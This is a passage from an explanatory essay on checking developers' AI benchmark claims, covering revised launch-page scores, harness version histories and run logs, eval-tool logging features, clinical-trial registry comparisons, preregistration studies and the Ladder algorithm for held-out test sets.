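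A tester can reduce this influence by asking someone who hasn't seen the answers to list the readings the question allows. The tester should then grade every agent's answer against that list, and can publish the score with and without the ambiguous tasks. With only 39 tasks in v1.1, each counts for 2.6 points, so two disputed verdicts could account for the whole gap between an agent at 92.3% and one at 97.4%.

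## What a version history can show a verifier

OpenAI published the launch page for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, took it down, and republished it later that afternoon with several benchmark scores changed. Some changed again by the next day. Writing for *Fortune*, Forlini compared copies of the page that a web archive had saved.

| Score on the launch page | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | Next day |
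|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

In the late-afternoon version, Astra's hallucination rate had halved, and its lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in mathematics had grown from about 10 points to 20. Its coding score also rose slightly, from 57.7% to 57.9%. Other changes raised the scores of comparison models. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, Fable 5.1 went from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. On OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench, a hacking test, Sol went from 5.5% to 11.5%, which made Astra's improvement over it look smaller. OpenAI later said it might restore the 5.5%,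 because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't use.

OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points with the saved version of the model, the scaffold and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the page would give its best estimate of what the available models can do. Separate research teams calculate the scores and send them to a central team, and rivals' scores usually come from published leaderboards. The company blamed the page's disappearance first on a software bug and then on an internet outage. It finally said that it couldn't disclose the reason, but that it was unrelated to the scores.

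Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the data company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised, because developers are often still changing the model and the test set-up in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that a company can also quickly rerun tests under different conditions, and that doing so helps its marketing.

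### What the saved pages prove

The copies prove that OpenAI changed the hallucination rates between 3:11 p.m. and 5:20 p.m. The 3:11 copy still listed them as 4.2% and 12.2%. If OpenAI had changed a figure and changed it back between two copies, nobody outside the company could tell.

The copies don't show why the numbers changed. Both hallucination rates fell by two to three points and later returned to their old values together, as one would expect if OpenAI had switched both models to another grader or set of questions and then switched back. Two separate reruns could have had the same effect. The change in figures matters to a customer because Sol hallucinated 2.9 times as often as Astra by the first pair and 4.7 times as often by the second.

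They also don't show how many runs OpenAI had to choose from. The FrontierMath figures give a small clue, because they all match whole numbers of problems out of 41. Fable 5.1's three scores would mean it solved 36, 32 and 34 problems. Four problems is a modest difference, and a lower reasoning level, an unlucky run or a deliberate choice among several runs could each explain it. The hallucination test can't be checked this way because, as Reuel and Hardy noted, the system card (OpenAI's technical report on the model) doesn't give the number of questions.

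A verifier, meaning an outside party that checks a developer's own test results, needs the developer's internal records to get further.

### Matching code changes to runs

The version history of the harness and the run log are useful together. The version history is the dated record of changes to the harness's code, prompts, graders and task lists. The run log records what happened in a single run of the test. Most software teams keep the version history in git, a program that saves each change as a commit with a date, an author, a short message and an identifier called a hash, which git calculates from the commit's contents.

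The code history and the run logs are not much use to a verifier without each other. A verifier can see from the code history that someone changed a prompt on Tuesday, but needs the run logs to see whether the score went up. The logs alone may not show what differed between two runs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, say a good log contains everything the agent received, each step it took, its final submission, and the grader's input, rubric and decision. People often leave out the grader's part, though graders cause some of the largest errors. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in METR's tasks that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% less capable than it was.

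The verifier starts by putting commits and runs on one timeline. The most useful fact about a change is often whether it came before or after the first score on the test tasks, because a tester who hasn't seen a score can't have reacted to it. The dates need checking, since they usually come from the developer's own computers. The company that hosts the code can say when it received a commit, and an outside model provider can say when it received a run's requests.

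Next, the verifier matches each run to its code version, prompt, grader and task list. The commit hash may not be enough, because a prompt can sit in a settings file outside the repository (the folder whose history git keeps), and a judge model accessed over the internet can change without a commit. It is safer to compare the prompt text, the judge's exact name and the task identifiers in the logs.

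A verifier can use the version history to count the distinct versions that produced a score. This count is the k in the best-of-k calculation, which estimates how much picking the best of k scores inflates the result. Missing a few versions changes that estimate only a little. A missing version matters more if it would have revealed a choice with a real effect on the score, such as a lenient judge that the developer tried and kept.

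A grid of scores with models down the side and test versions across the top shows which fixes only one model received. If the developer's model has scores under all nine versions and the rival has them only under the first two, the comparison isn't fair, even if each change was justified. The grid also shows how the published score ranks among the unpublished ones. A published score that is the highest of nine needs more explanation than one in the middle.

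A verifier can also measure how much one change contributed to the score by using the code from an earlier commit to re-grade the saved answers or rerun the model.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer compares its new model, A, with a rival, B, on 200 questions. A parser extracts each answer and a judge model grades it. The version history has eight entries, and the scores come from matching run logs.

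| Entry | Commit message | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monday 09:10 | Add harness and 200 tasks | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| 2. Monday 11:40 | Fix parser: answers in bold came back empty | 64.0% (re-graded) | 65.5% (re-graded) |
| 3. Monday 14:05 | Ask for the answer on the last line | 65.5% | Not run |
| 4. Monday 15:30 | Tweak prompt | 63.5% | Not run |
| 5. Monday 17:20 | Prompt v3 | 67.5% | Not run |
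| 6. Tuesday 10:15 | Switch judge, old one is being retired | 69.0% (re-graded) | Not re-graded |
| 7. Tuesday 13:50 | Drop 10 flaky tasks | 71.6% | Not recalculated |
| 8. Tuesday 15:00 | Results table for launch | 71.6% (published) | 65.5% (published) |

Entry 1 supports the claim that A trailed B by two points when both ran in the same harness. It doesn't show that these were the first runs, because the developer committed the whole harness at once and may have worked on it elsewhere for weeks before that.

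Entry 2 looks like a bug fix. The verifier can find a bold answer in the saved outputs, run the old parser on it and see that it returns nothing. The fix applied to both models and changed six verdicts for A and five for B, all from fail to pass. Of the criteria for telling a fix from a convenient change, the main one not yet met is a check of the passes, which the verifier can do by reading a random sample.

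Entries 3 to 5 are elicitation. Only entry 3 has an informative message, but the saved text shows what changed in the other two. Counting the original, the developer tried four prompts and kept the best, which scored 2.4 points above the average of the four. Each score's standard error on 200 questions is about 3.4 points. If the prompts were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, luck alone would put the best of four about 1.6 points above the average, so there is little evidence that the third edit helped. The entries support the claim that A scores around 65% with a sensible prompt, but they don't support any comparison with B, because B never got a new prompt.

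The reason in entry 6 is easy to check, because providers usually announce when they retire a model. But the announcement would only justify dropping the old judge, not choosing this replacement. The run logs also contain a run from 09:40 on Tuesday that matches no commit. In that run, a different replacement judge gave A 66.0%. The developer therefore tried at least two new judges and kept the one that gave A a higher score. The developer may have had a good reason, such as better agreement with human graders, but didn't record one. When the verifier applies the chosen judge to B's saved answers, B's score rises from 65.5% to 67.0%.

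For entry 7, the verifier compares the two task lists and reads the logs for the ten missing tasks. All ten had network errors, so "flaky" is accurate. But five tasks that the developer kept had the same errors, and A had passed all five, compared with only two of the ten dropped tasks. If the developer had dropped all 15, A would have scored 70.8% instead of 71.6%, so the one-sided selection raised its score by 0.8 points.

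Entry 8 compares A's score on 190 tasks with the new judge to B's score on 200 tasks with the old one. B had passed four of the ten dropped tasks. On the remaining 190 with the new judge, B would score 68.4%, and A's published lead would shrink from 6.1 points to 3.2. A also gained 3.5 points from prompt edits that were not tried on B. The records can't show whether A is better than B, but they do show that running B with the third prompt would help answer the question.

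### What current tools record

A verifier can do this kind of check only if the software recorded the necessary details during the run. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the log format reference for its Inspect software, lists most of what the verifier needed in the example. Each log can hold the time, a run identifier, the address of the code repository, the commit hash and the versions of installed packages. It also has fields for the task version, the scorers, the identifiers of the tasks, the limits on the run, and any extra models with their roles, such as judge.

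A field called "dirty" shows whether the code had uncommitted changes. In the example, the 09:40 run would carry this flag if the engineer had edited the judge setting in the code without committing the change. A verifier can tell from the flag that the hash doesn't fully identify the code, but not what changed. Inspect also lets an operator change some settings during a run, such as the time limit, and logs the new value with the time and the person responsible.

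Inspect has a function for correcting scores after a run. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, it keeps the original score and every later one, with the author and reason for each edit, and recalculates the totals. A verifier could list the edited scores and count how many went up, as a quick test for one-sided checking. Testers can also mark attempts as invalid and give a reason. When someone retries a crashed run, Inspect writes a new log and leaves the old one in place, so a count of the logs still includes the failed run.

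These features help an honest team track its own work. They offer less protection against a dishonest one because, according to the guide, "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it". Someone can edit a score directly in the file, without using the correction function, and the log will contain no sign of the change. Re-scoring a log also runs code named in the log, so UK AISI advises people to re-score only logs they trust. A verifier can't assume a log is trustworthy and should re-score it on an isolated machine.

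EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source harness, records somewhat less. Its *Entry Points* shows that the harness stores each set of results with a git hash, the date, the random seeds, any limit on the number of questions, the generation settings and details of the computing environment. *Entry Points* mentions no flag for uncommitted changes.

Tasks in that harness have their own version numbers. lm-evaluation-harness' *Your First Task* tells contributors to give each new task a version "for reproducibility", raise the number whenever they make a breaking change, and add a note to the task's changelog. But in the harness's *Task Configuration Reference*, the version is one entry in an optional field for free-form notes, so the rule depends on contributors remembering it.

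Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tasks for Inspect, has a stricter scheme. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* requires every task to have a version, such as 3-D. The number goes up when a change could make results non-comparable, such as a bug fix that affects results or a change to the scoring, data or prompts. The letter changes when people have to invoke the task differently. Neither part ever returns to an earlier value. *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains that run logs include the number, and that two logs with the same number are comparable. *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns that without such a check, people may credit a model with an improvement that came from a change to the test.

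The scheme sensibly treats a bug fix and a new prompt alike, because either can make an old score misleading. But the version number covers only changes the maintainers know about. A developer who edits the prompt in a private copy of task 3-D can still truthfully report that it ran 3-D, or at least that its log records 3-D, so the verifier has to compare the code as well as the version number.

Verifiers rarely have records this good. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the published results they collected lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. For the median benchmark, the documentation filled only 10.7% of the fields they looked for. Records are better for some agent tests, since SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release logs with their scores.

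### How routine repairs are

The history of almost any harness contains a long list of fixes, so a verifier needs some idea of how many is normal. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 19,638 issues (bug reports, feature requests and questions posted on a project's public page) from 57 open-source harnesses. They labelled a sample by hand, then had a language model classify the rest. The model classified 16,560 issues as being about running evaluations.

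Most of these issues had nothing to do with wrong scores. People asked for missing features (24.3%), ran into poor documentation (20.3%) or found that the software accepted invalid inputs (17.2%). Another 8.3% were what Zhao and colleagues call algorithmic errors, where the code runs normally but gives an incorrect result. That is about 1,370 issues, or 24 per harness on average. Algorithmic errors were the largest group among issues about the scoring stage, at 25.9%.

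These errors are dangerous because they don't crash the program. lm-evaluation-harness gave Llama 3.1 8B almost perfect scores on every summarisation task in the LongBench benchmark, and the error went unnoticed until a user compared the scores with published results. The harness also scored more than 8,000 answers incorrectly on a version of BBQ, a test of social bias, because the code relied on the "unknown" answers always being in the same positions. A third error affected a widely used measure of how well a model outlines objects in images. The formula penalised areas that the model missed but not areas it wrongly included, so it could only overstate scores.

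So a commit that repairs a grader isn't suspicious in itself, and a busy harness with no such commits would be more surprising. The evidence is indirect, though, because Zhao and colleagues counted reports rather than repairs, and their count gives a trivial fault the same weight as one that changed a leaderboard. They also studied popular public projects, where many users look for mistakes. A company's private harness has fewer users, so it may contain more undiscovered errors.

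Only 8.8% of the harnesses could automatically alert someone when a score got worse between runs. In the rest, a person usually has to notice that something looks wrong, so developers are still more likely to investigate disappointing scores than good ones, even where repairs are routine. A verifier learns more from how the developer found each fault and which models got the fix than from the number of fixes.

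### Clinical-trial registries

Medical researchers have used version histories to study changed plans on a large scale. Before a clinical trial starts, its organisers are supposed to enter it in a public registry such as ClinicalTrials.gov and name a primary outcome, the main measure for judging the treatment. Switching the outcome after seeing the data gives them the same freedom as switching a benchmark's scoring rule. Carlisle (2022), in *Analysis of clinical trial registry entry histories*, notes that organisers can edit the entry at any time, though people often regard it as fixed. ClinicalTrials.gov and its German counterpart keep every dated version. Researchers used to open these one at a time in a browser, and Carlisle wrote software that downloads them in bulk.

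Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, used that software to study all 1,746 eligible randomised trials completed at German university medical centres between 2009 and 2017. In 393 trials (23%), the organisers changed the registered primary outcome after the trial had started. In 142 (8% of all the trials), the change was major, meaning they added or dropped a primary outcome or swapped one with a secondary outcome. In 36 trials, they made a major change after publishing the results.

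Holst and colleagues also compared the registry with the published paper for a random sample of 292 trials. In 120 trials, the outcome in the paper differed from the latest registry entry. In another 41, the two matched, but earlier versions of the entry showed that the outcome had changed. In total, the outcome changed in 161 trials (55%), and a reader who checked only the latest entry would have missed a quarter of them. Only two of the 161 papers mentioned the change.

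Similarly, a reader of an AI leaderboard will usually find that the current harness and score agree, because the maintainers updated both. Only the old versions can show that they changed.

The registry studies also show the limits of counting changes. Many changes were harmless, such as adding that family members would record a patient's seizures, and Holst and colleagues couldn't tell from the entries whether the organisers had seen any data before making a change. Their reviewers agreed well on changes between registry versions (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less well on differences between the registry and the paper (0.46), partly because papers often didn't say clearly which outcome was primary. AI verifiers should expect a similar gap, because comparing two structured logs is fairly mechanical, but comparing a log with a footnote on a launch page requires interpretation.

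A smaller, earlier study, *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, examined trials in leading medical journals. Among 123 trials whose organisers had edited the registry entry before publication, the median number of edits was four and the highest was 38. In 31 trials, at least one edit was major, most often to an outcome or the planned number of patients. The range suggests that the number of edits alone is a poor guide to whether any of them mattered.

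Not every register keeps old versions. *Aggregating and analysing clinical trials data from multiple public registers* describes software that covers several registers, of which only ClinicalTrials.gov supplied past versions directly. For the European Union's register, users could build a history only by repeating a search and saving what had changed, so they would miss any version that was replaced between searches. The record of the Astra launch page could be missing versions for the same reason.

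A registry that keeps old versions has an advantage over most AI test records. The organisers can add a new version but can't remove the old ones, because someone else holds them. An AI developer, by contrast, usually holds its own code history and run logs.

### Gaps in the record

Git lets a programmer delete a commit, change its date or squash several commits into one. Many teams squash commits routinely to make the history easier to read. In the worked example, squashing entries 3 to 5 would leave a single commit called "Update prompt", and the two rejected prompts would disappear. Run logs that record commit hashes can reveal some of these changes. Each commit's hash depends on its contents and on the commit before it, so rewriting an old commit changes its hash and every later one. If a log contains a hash that no longer exists in the repository, somebody has rewritten or deleted something.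 A verifier who saved an earlier copy of the repository can find out what changed.

Runs outside the repository are harder to detect. An engineer can test a prompt on a laptop, or send the logs to another folder and later delete them. Inspect's file names contain a time, a task name and an identifier rather than a running number, so a deleted log leaves no gap in a sequence. The verifier can look for outside traces, such as an invoice for more model use than the logs account for. Inspect also logs the request identifiers that several commercial providers assign, so a provider could confirm that a particular request was made. But this works poorly in the most important case, when a developer tests its own model on its own computers, because the provider and the developer are the same company.

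People can see results without completing a logged run. An engineer might paste five of the test questions into a chat window, see the model get the format wrong and rewrite the prompt before the first logged run. The timeline would show the new prompt before any score, and the verifier would wrongly conclude that the results couldn't have influenced it. Someone might also watch the scores come in and stop a run that was going badly. Inspect still writes a log when someone interrupts a run, so a verifier should count both completed and cancelled runs.

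The saved code shows exactly what changed, even if the commit message only says "Tweak prompt". But a vague message leaves out the reason for the change, and a later explanation is weaker evidence than one written at the time, because the developer now knows how the change turned out. Large commits are a bigger problem than vague messages. If one commit reorganises 40 files and also loosens the grader's matching rule, a reviewer can easily miss the line that affects the score.

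A version history can prove that unreported runs happened. Because it may have gaps, finding no such runs proves little unless an outside party held the records or can confirm that they are complete. A developer whose tidy logs show many attempts may also look worse than one that kept no logs, so a verifier who penalises every visible attempt will encourage developers to keep fewer records.

Even a complete history can't establish intent. The engineer who dropped ten flaky tasks and left five others in may have read only the failed attempts, found real network errors and never thought about the passes. Or the engineer may have gone looking for failures to remove. The commit, the logs and the score would be identical in both cases. The verifier can correct the score without knowing which happened, by treating all 15 tasks alike and giving both models the same judge and prompt.

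## Fixing the choices in advance and declaring departures

A verifier with complete records can list every change a developer made, but can't tell which of them the developer would still have made if the scores had been different. A dated plan helps. If the developer of model A had deposited its rules on Monday morning, before the first run, the verifier could check each of the eight commits against them and would need an explanation only for those that broke the rules.

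Most countries require this kind of preregistration for clinical trials, and many psychology journals encourage it. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls it virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation. A few recent studies have tried it, and their records show which problems preregistration does and doesn't catch.

### What goes into a plan

For the comparison of models A and B on 200 questions, a workable plan could fit on a page.

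| Choice | What the developer could have written before the first run |
|---|---|
| Models | The exact version of A and of B, and the dates of access |
| Scaffold and prompts | The full text. Up to four prompts for each model, tried on 50 practice questions; the best one goes into the main run |
| Budget | The same token limit, time limit and number of retries for both |
| Grader | The parser's code and the judge's exact version. If the provider retires the judge, use the replacement that agrees most often with people on the practice answers |
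| Exclusions | Rerun any attempt with a network error once. If it fails again, drop the question for both models, even if one of them had passed it |
| Runs | Three per model, with the average as the score |
| Analysis | The difference in pass rate, with a 95% interval |
| Bugs | Fix only faults that someone can demonstrate without knowing the score. Re-grade both models, check a random sample of passes, and publish the scores before and after |

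In the example, A trailed B until the developer began making changes for A alone. The rules that cover both models would therefore have been the most important part of the page. Under those rules, the developer could still have fixed its parser.

Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a fuller template. She wrote it for studies that treat AI agents as participants in behavioural experiments, but most of it also fits benchmarks. She asks for the exact model version and access date because providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. Gringras had a related problem and had to discard 2,000 responses that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. So someone has to check the logs to see which model answered, in addition to naming the model in the plan.

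Vaccaro also wants researchers to disclose how many prompts they tried in pilot work, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Trying 15 prompts before registering one isn't necessarily wrong, but the researchers may have chosen that one because it gave the result they expected.

Testers should choose the number of tasks and runs based on the smallest difference that would matter. Gringras calculated that 500 cases per group would give him an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 5.8 points from a score of 90%. A tester who does this calculation first may find that the planned test can't answer the question before paying to run it.

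Rules for handling bugs are the hardest to write. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) allowed a change only if it left the model requests, parsing, scoring and order of calls unchanged, with a written note and a dry run to prove it. Any other change required a new registration. This very strict rule suits a study that a small team can restart. A company with a launch date would probably break it quickly, and would do better with a looser rule that it follows.

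### PREP-Eval's six phases

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues turn preregistration into a protocol for AI evaluations, with task lists for each step. They modelled it on a standard procedure for data-mining projects.

In the first phase, evaluators write down why they are running the test, what would count as success, and what resources and constraints they have. In the second, they choose and justify the method and specify the analysis. In the third, they draw up a project plan and deposit everything they have written so far in a repository that records the date. They can make the deposit public or show it only to a review board or another trusted party, and they can leave out sensitive details. The last three phases are data collection, analysis and conclusions, and the evaluators finish by filing a report alongside the original plan.

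Carro and colleagues expect plans to change and name the points where this is likely. A pilot may reveal unclear instructions or broken tools, so evaluators revise the protocol and record what they learned. A first look at the full data may lead them to change the analysis or the rules for excluding tasks. Later they may find that a statistical assumption doesn't hold. In the final report, evaluators list and explain every departure. Carro and colleagues consider departures "completely acceptable, provided the deviations can be explained clearly".

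That condition is too weak for some of these changes. An evaluator who changes the exclusion rules after looking at the data has the freedom that preregistration is supposed to remove, and can nearly always explain the change. The developer who dropped ten flaky tasks had a clear explanation. The task lists have an item for the reason for each departure, but none for the score that the original rule would have produced. Adding that score would usually take little work, and would let readers judge the departure by its effect on the score as well as by the reason for it.

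Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six cases. Five are published studies that they rewrote in the protocol's format afterwards, and the sixth is hypothetical, so none tests whether the protocol changes what evaluators do. In one of the five, a team looked for prompts that would make GPT-3 produce false statements. The rewritten version gives the target as a falsehood rate above 70%, and the team reached 74% on 100 prompts. The standard error is about 4.4 points, so the result is barely distinguishable from the target. The team had registered nothing, so an outsider can't check whether it set the target before seeing the result.

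Carro and colleagues say the protocol is a poor fit for evaluations on very short timelines and for routine ones with settled methods. Launch-week benchmark runs are often both rushed and routine. But a developer that runs the same 20 benchmarks for every model could write one plan, reuse it, and register only the changes. It would also be hard to argue that the methods are settled when prompts, scaffolds and graders vary so much between tests with the same name.

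### Committing before the model exists

Preregistration works in medicine partly because the patients' results don't exist yet when the plan is registered. A language model can be tested at any time, so a tester can run it on Monday, see which set-up scores best, and register that set-up on Tuesday without mentioning the earlier runs.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) closes this gap by having researchers commit to a set-up and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until it gives the wanted result. The paper is about research that uses language models as measuring instruments, for example to classify texts, but benchmarks have the same problem.

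They built two tasks where any positive finding had to be false. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews was AI-generated. All the reviews dated from 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available, so the right answer was 0%. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, so the models should have picked the second day about half the time.

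The researchers prepared 11 configurations. Some differed only in temperature or the number of items per prompt, while others tried to influence the model's answers, for instance by suggesting that polished wording could be a sign of AI. A configuration counted as a successful hack if a model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-generated, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. The researchers tried the configurations on existing models, then deposited the plan on March 25, 2026, six days before Grok 4.20 came out.

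Seven configurations had produced a false finding on the last model before the deposit, and six of them failed to do so on Grok 4.20. Thomas and colleagues also counted, across all 20 models in order of release, how often a hack that worked on one model would have failed on the next. It would have failed in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%). With so few cases the intervals are wide, from 53.5% to 87.5% for the reviews.

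The study itself departed slightly from its plan. The last model before the deposit was GPT 5.4, which had just come out and wasn't among the pilot models listed in the plan, and the count of six out of seven depends on it. The published scores also allow a check with the previous model, GPT 5.3 Chat. Five configurations worked on that model and none of them worked on Grok 4.20, so the departure didn't make the result look stronger.

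A bigger reservation is that many of the "hacks" the method blocked were probably luck or quirks of one model, which would tend to disappear in any fresh measurement. On 100 diary pairs, random guessing would reach 53% about 31% of the time. Only two results in the whole diary task reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance. The method is good at removing errors due to luck or one model's quirks, but it would do less about a lenient judge or a generous time limit, because those can help the next model just as much.

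Waiting for a newer model isn't enough unless researchers also commit to their choices in advance. Four of the six models released after the deposit gave a false finding under at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher who was free to search the configurations could still have found one. The median wait from a random date to the next release was only about ten days. When Thomas and colleagues added real effects to the diary data, the next model detected them about as often as a second run of the same model did.

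An independent tester could adopt this for benchmarks fairly easily, by freezing the harness on current models and then running it on later ones. The plan would need a rule for which releases qualify, precise enough for a stranger to apply, and a rule for dropping a model that can't work with the set-up. Thomas and colleagues, for example, discarded any model if more than half of its outputs were unreadable. The method works less well for a developer, because its next model exists inside the company for months before release, in many versions, and outsiders can't see when the developer first ran the test on one of them.

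### A study that published its departures

Gringras tested whether safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold. He ran six models on four safety benchmarks, without a scaffold and in three different scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 responses. One scaffold, which splits each question into sub-questions for separate calls to the model, lowered the pooled safety score by 7.3 points. The other two lowered it by 0.8 points each, within the two-point margin he had registered as too small to matter.

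His deviation log has nine entries. He marks four as resolved because the final analysis follows the plan after all. The other five are real departures.

| Planned | Done |
|---|---|
| A statistical model with a random effect for each test case | A simpler regression that groups errors by test case |
| Up to 2,048 output tokens in the scaffolds | 1,024, because of a configuration error |
| Five models | Six, with one added before unblinding |
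| 1,000 to 2,000 alternative analyses | 18 main ones and 384 exploratory ones |
| Length of context not specified | Short context only in the main analysis |

None of these could plausibly account for a 7.3-point drop, but they matter more for the small effects. With ReAct, a scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, 3.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's multiple-choice answers were unreadable, compared with 1.0% without a scaffold. The lower token limit may have cut some of those answers short. ReAct lowered Gemini's score on those tests by 1.6 points when unreadable answers were counted as wrong, but raised it by 0.6 points when they were left out. Without Gemini, ReAct's overall effect shrinks from 0.8 points to 0.4 and is no longer statistically significant. Readers can spot the possible link to the token limit because the change is listed in the log.

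Gringras had also registered the wrong questions for one benchmark. The items he meant to use to test sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, turned out to be factual questions about AI. He registered an addendum with new items and kept the old ones as a control. If he had followed the original plan, he would have measured knowledge about AI instead of sycophancy.

Gringras found the most dramatic fault, which had nothing to do with the plan, while trying out agent frameworks of the kind used in real products. A faulty search pattern in the code that read the answers had produced a 48-point gap in factual recall. In the same part of the work, a missing formatting step produced an apparent score of 0% for epistemic humility. He found both faults by reading raw responses next to their scores.

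A 48-point gap is hard to miss. If the same fault had an effect of only three points, it would quite possibly have ended up in the results, and the plan would have made them look more trustworthy. A tester can guard against this by also planning which responses to read, for example 50 random ones from every condition, before anyone knows which conditions look odd.

### Faults that a plan leaves in place

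Xu and Chen started from a result of this kind. A search for a better harness around a small language model, tuned on data about ageing, had found a change that raised the score, and the gain held up on a second batch of questions. Later audits showed that the original harness had read none of the 556 answers, so almost any repair would have looked like progress. Turning off the model's reasoning, which nobody had tried, worked about as well as the change and used less than half the tokens. Worst of all, the software had been including the reference answer to each question in the conversation it sent to the model. The second batch couldn't expose this because it went through the same software.

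They then preregistered four studies. In part of the first two, they put known faults into the pipeline one at a time and checked whether repeating the test on new questions would reproduce the distortion. It did in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate. In one case, a fault changed the reference answer for about a fifth of the questions and shifted the score by 9.7 points on one sample and 9.0 on the next, so the repeat would have wrongly reassured a tester.

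The other 11 cases are less reassuring than they sound, because none of them amounts to someone noticing the fault. Seven were inconclusive, and in four the distortion was too small on one sample or differed too much between the two. Seven of the nine successes also follow almost automatically from how the faults work, so we can infer little about real pipelines from the overall rate. Whatever the rate, fresh questions test whether a result was luck, so they can miss the systematic errors of a broken grader.

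Simple checks did better in the original case, and a tester can include them in the plan. One is to compare the number of tokens sent with the number expected, which would reveal an extra answer in the prompt. Another is to report what a trivial strategy would score. Two harnesses found by search for the model Qwen3-14B scored 54.0% and 54.5%, about 34 points above the starting set-up, but giving the most common answer every time would have scored 53.9%. On questions about whether a person survived ten years, the model answered "Yes" at least 94.6% of the time with these harnesses.

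Xu and Chen are unusually strict with themselves about departures from their plans. Before the fourth study, they promised to record digital fingerprints of the exact prompts before a certain stage. They missed that deadline, so they treat every result of the study as descriptive. In the third study, one set had 977 questions, below the minimum of 1,000, so they ran it without drawing any formal conclusion.

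The plan still had gaps. Its rule for classifying results covered only two cases, so Xu and Chen had to settle one label after seeing the outputs. The code for a warning flag also didn't match the plan's written definition. It returned "yes" for four searches where the definition implied "no", though no conclusion depended on the flag. Three more changes affected when a search would stop or restart, and Xu and Chen acknowledge that nobody knows what the original code would have selected.

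For each exception, their log gives the date, the reason, the rule and the outputs they had seen by then. Most logs lack the last item. An entry such as "We changed the time limit on Tuesday" is much more informative if it adds "after seeing model A's score but not B's".

### Adjusting freely and holding tasks back

A tester who doesn't want to fix the set-up in advance can instead adjust it freely on practice tasks and rely on the score from held-out tasks, as long as that score doesn't influence any further choice. Xu and Chen combined the two approaches, using 40% of the items for searching, 20% for a first check and 40% for the final test.

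Held-out tasks give less protection the more the tester uses them. If the tester checks the held-out score, changes the prompt, checks again and keeps whatever helped, the held-out tasks have become practice tasks. Xu and Chen cite a study by Hu and Tang of automatic improvement loops that also kept whatever raised the score. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high when the loops had 16 tasks to select on, and off by far less when they had 256.

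Repeated looks can do more damage than picking the best of several versions. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed this in a 2015 paper on machine-learning competitions, *The Ladder*, with an attack that needs no ability at all. In a variant of it, someone submits k lists of random answers to n yes-or-no questions and sees the score of each. They reverse every list that scored below 50%, then answer each question by majority vote among the lists. Each list is now slightly better than chance on these particular questions, and the vote adds up the slight advantages. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the final score is roughly:

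score = Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

With 500 questions and 100 lists, the vote scores about 64%, while the best single list would score about 56%. With 500 lists, the vote scores about 79%. On new questions, it would score 50%.

An honest engineer does something similar but milder. The engineer learns a little about those particular tasks from each look at the held-out score, and builds some of that information into the harness with each change they keep.

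Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder algorithm, limits how much each look reveals. The holder of the tasks sets a margin η. When a new submission beats the best published score by more than η, the holder publishes its score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise the holder repeats the old best. With a margin of two points, a series of submissions might go like this:

| Submission | Actual held-out score | Published score |
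|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.4% | 70% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 70% |
| 3 | 69.0% | 70% |
| 4 | 72.6% | 72% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 72% |
| 6 | 74.8% | 74% |

The person submitting can't tell that the second version did slightly better than the first, or that the third did worse. The random-answer attack fails because it relies on that information. With a two-point margin, the published score can rise at most 50 times, however many submissions there are, so the feedback can steer someone in relatively few ways.

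Blum and Hardt proved that, with a suitable margin, the error in the best published score is at most of the order of:

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The number of submissions, k, appears only inside the logarithm, so going from 100 submissions to 200 hardly changes the guarantee. But the guarantee is weak for small tests. With 100 submissions, and ignoring the constant, the error bound is 28 points for 500 tasks and about 7 points for 50,000. These are worst cases, and the error should usually be much smaller. Still, for an agent benchmark with 89 tasks, it makes more sense to look at the results once or twice and then write new tasks.

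The Ladder also works only if the score is all that anyone sees. Transcripts of held-out runs reveal far more than the score, so once someone makes fixes based on them, the tasks no longer work as a held-out test, however coarsely the score is rounded. Someone other than the tuner also has to hold the tasks, because a developer that keeps its own held-out set can always look at the exact score.

### Reporting every reasonable set-up

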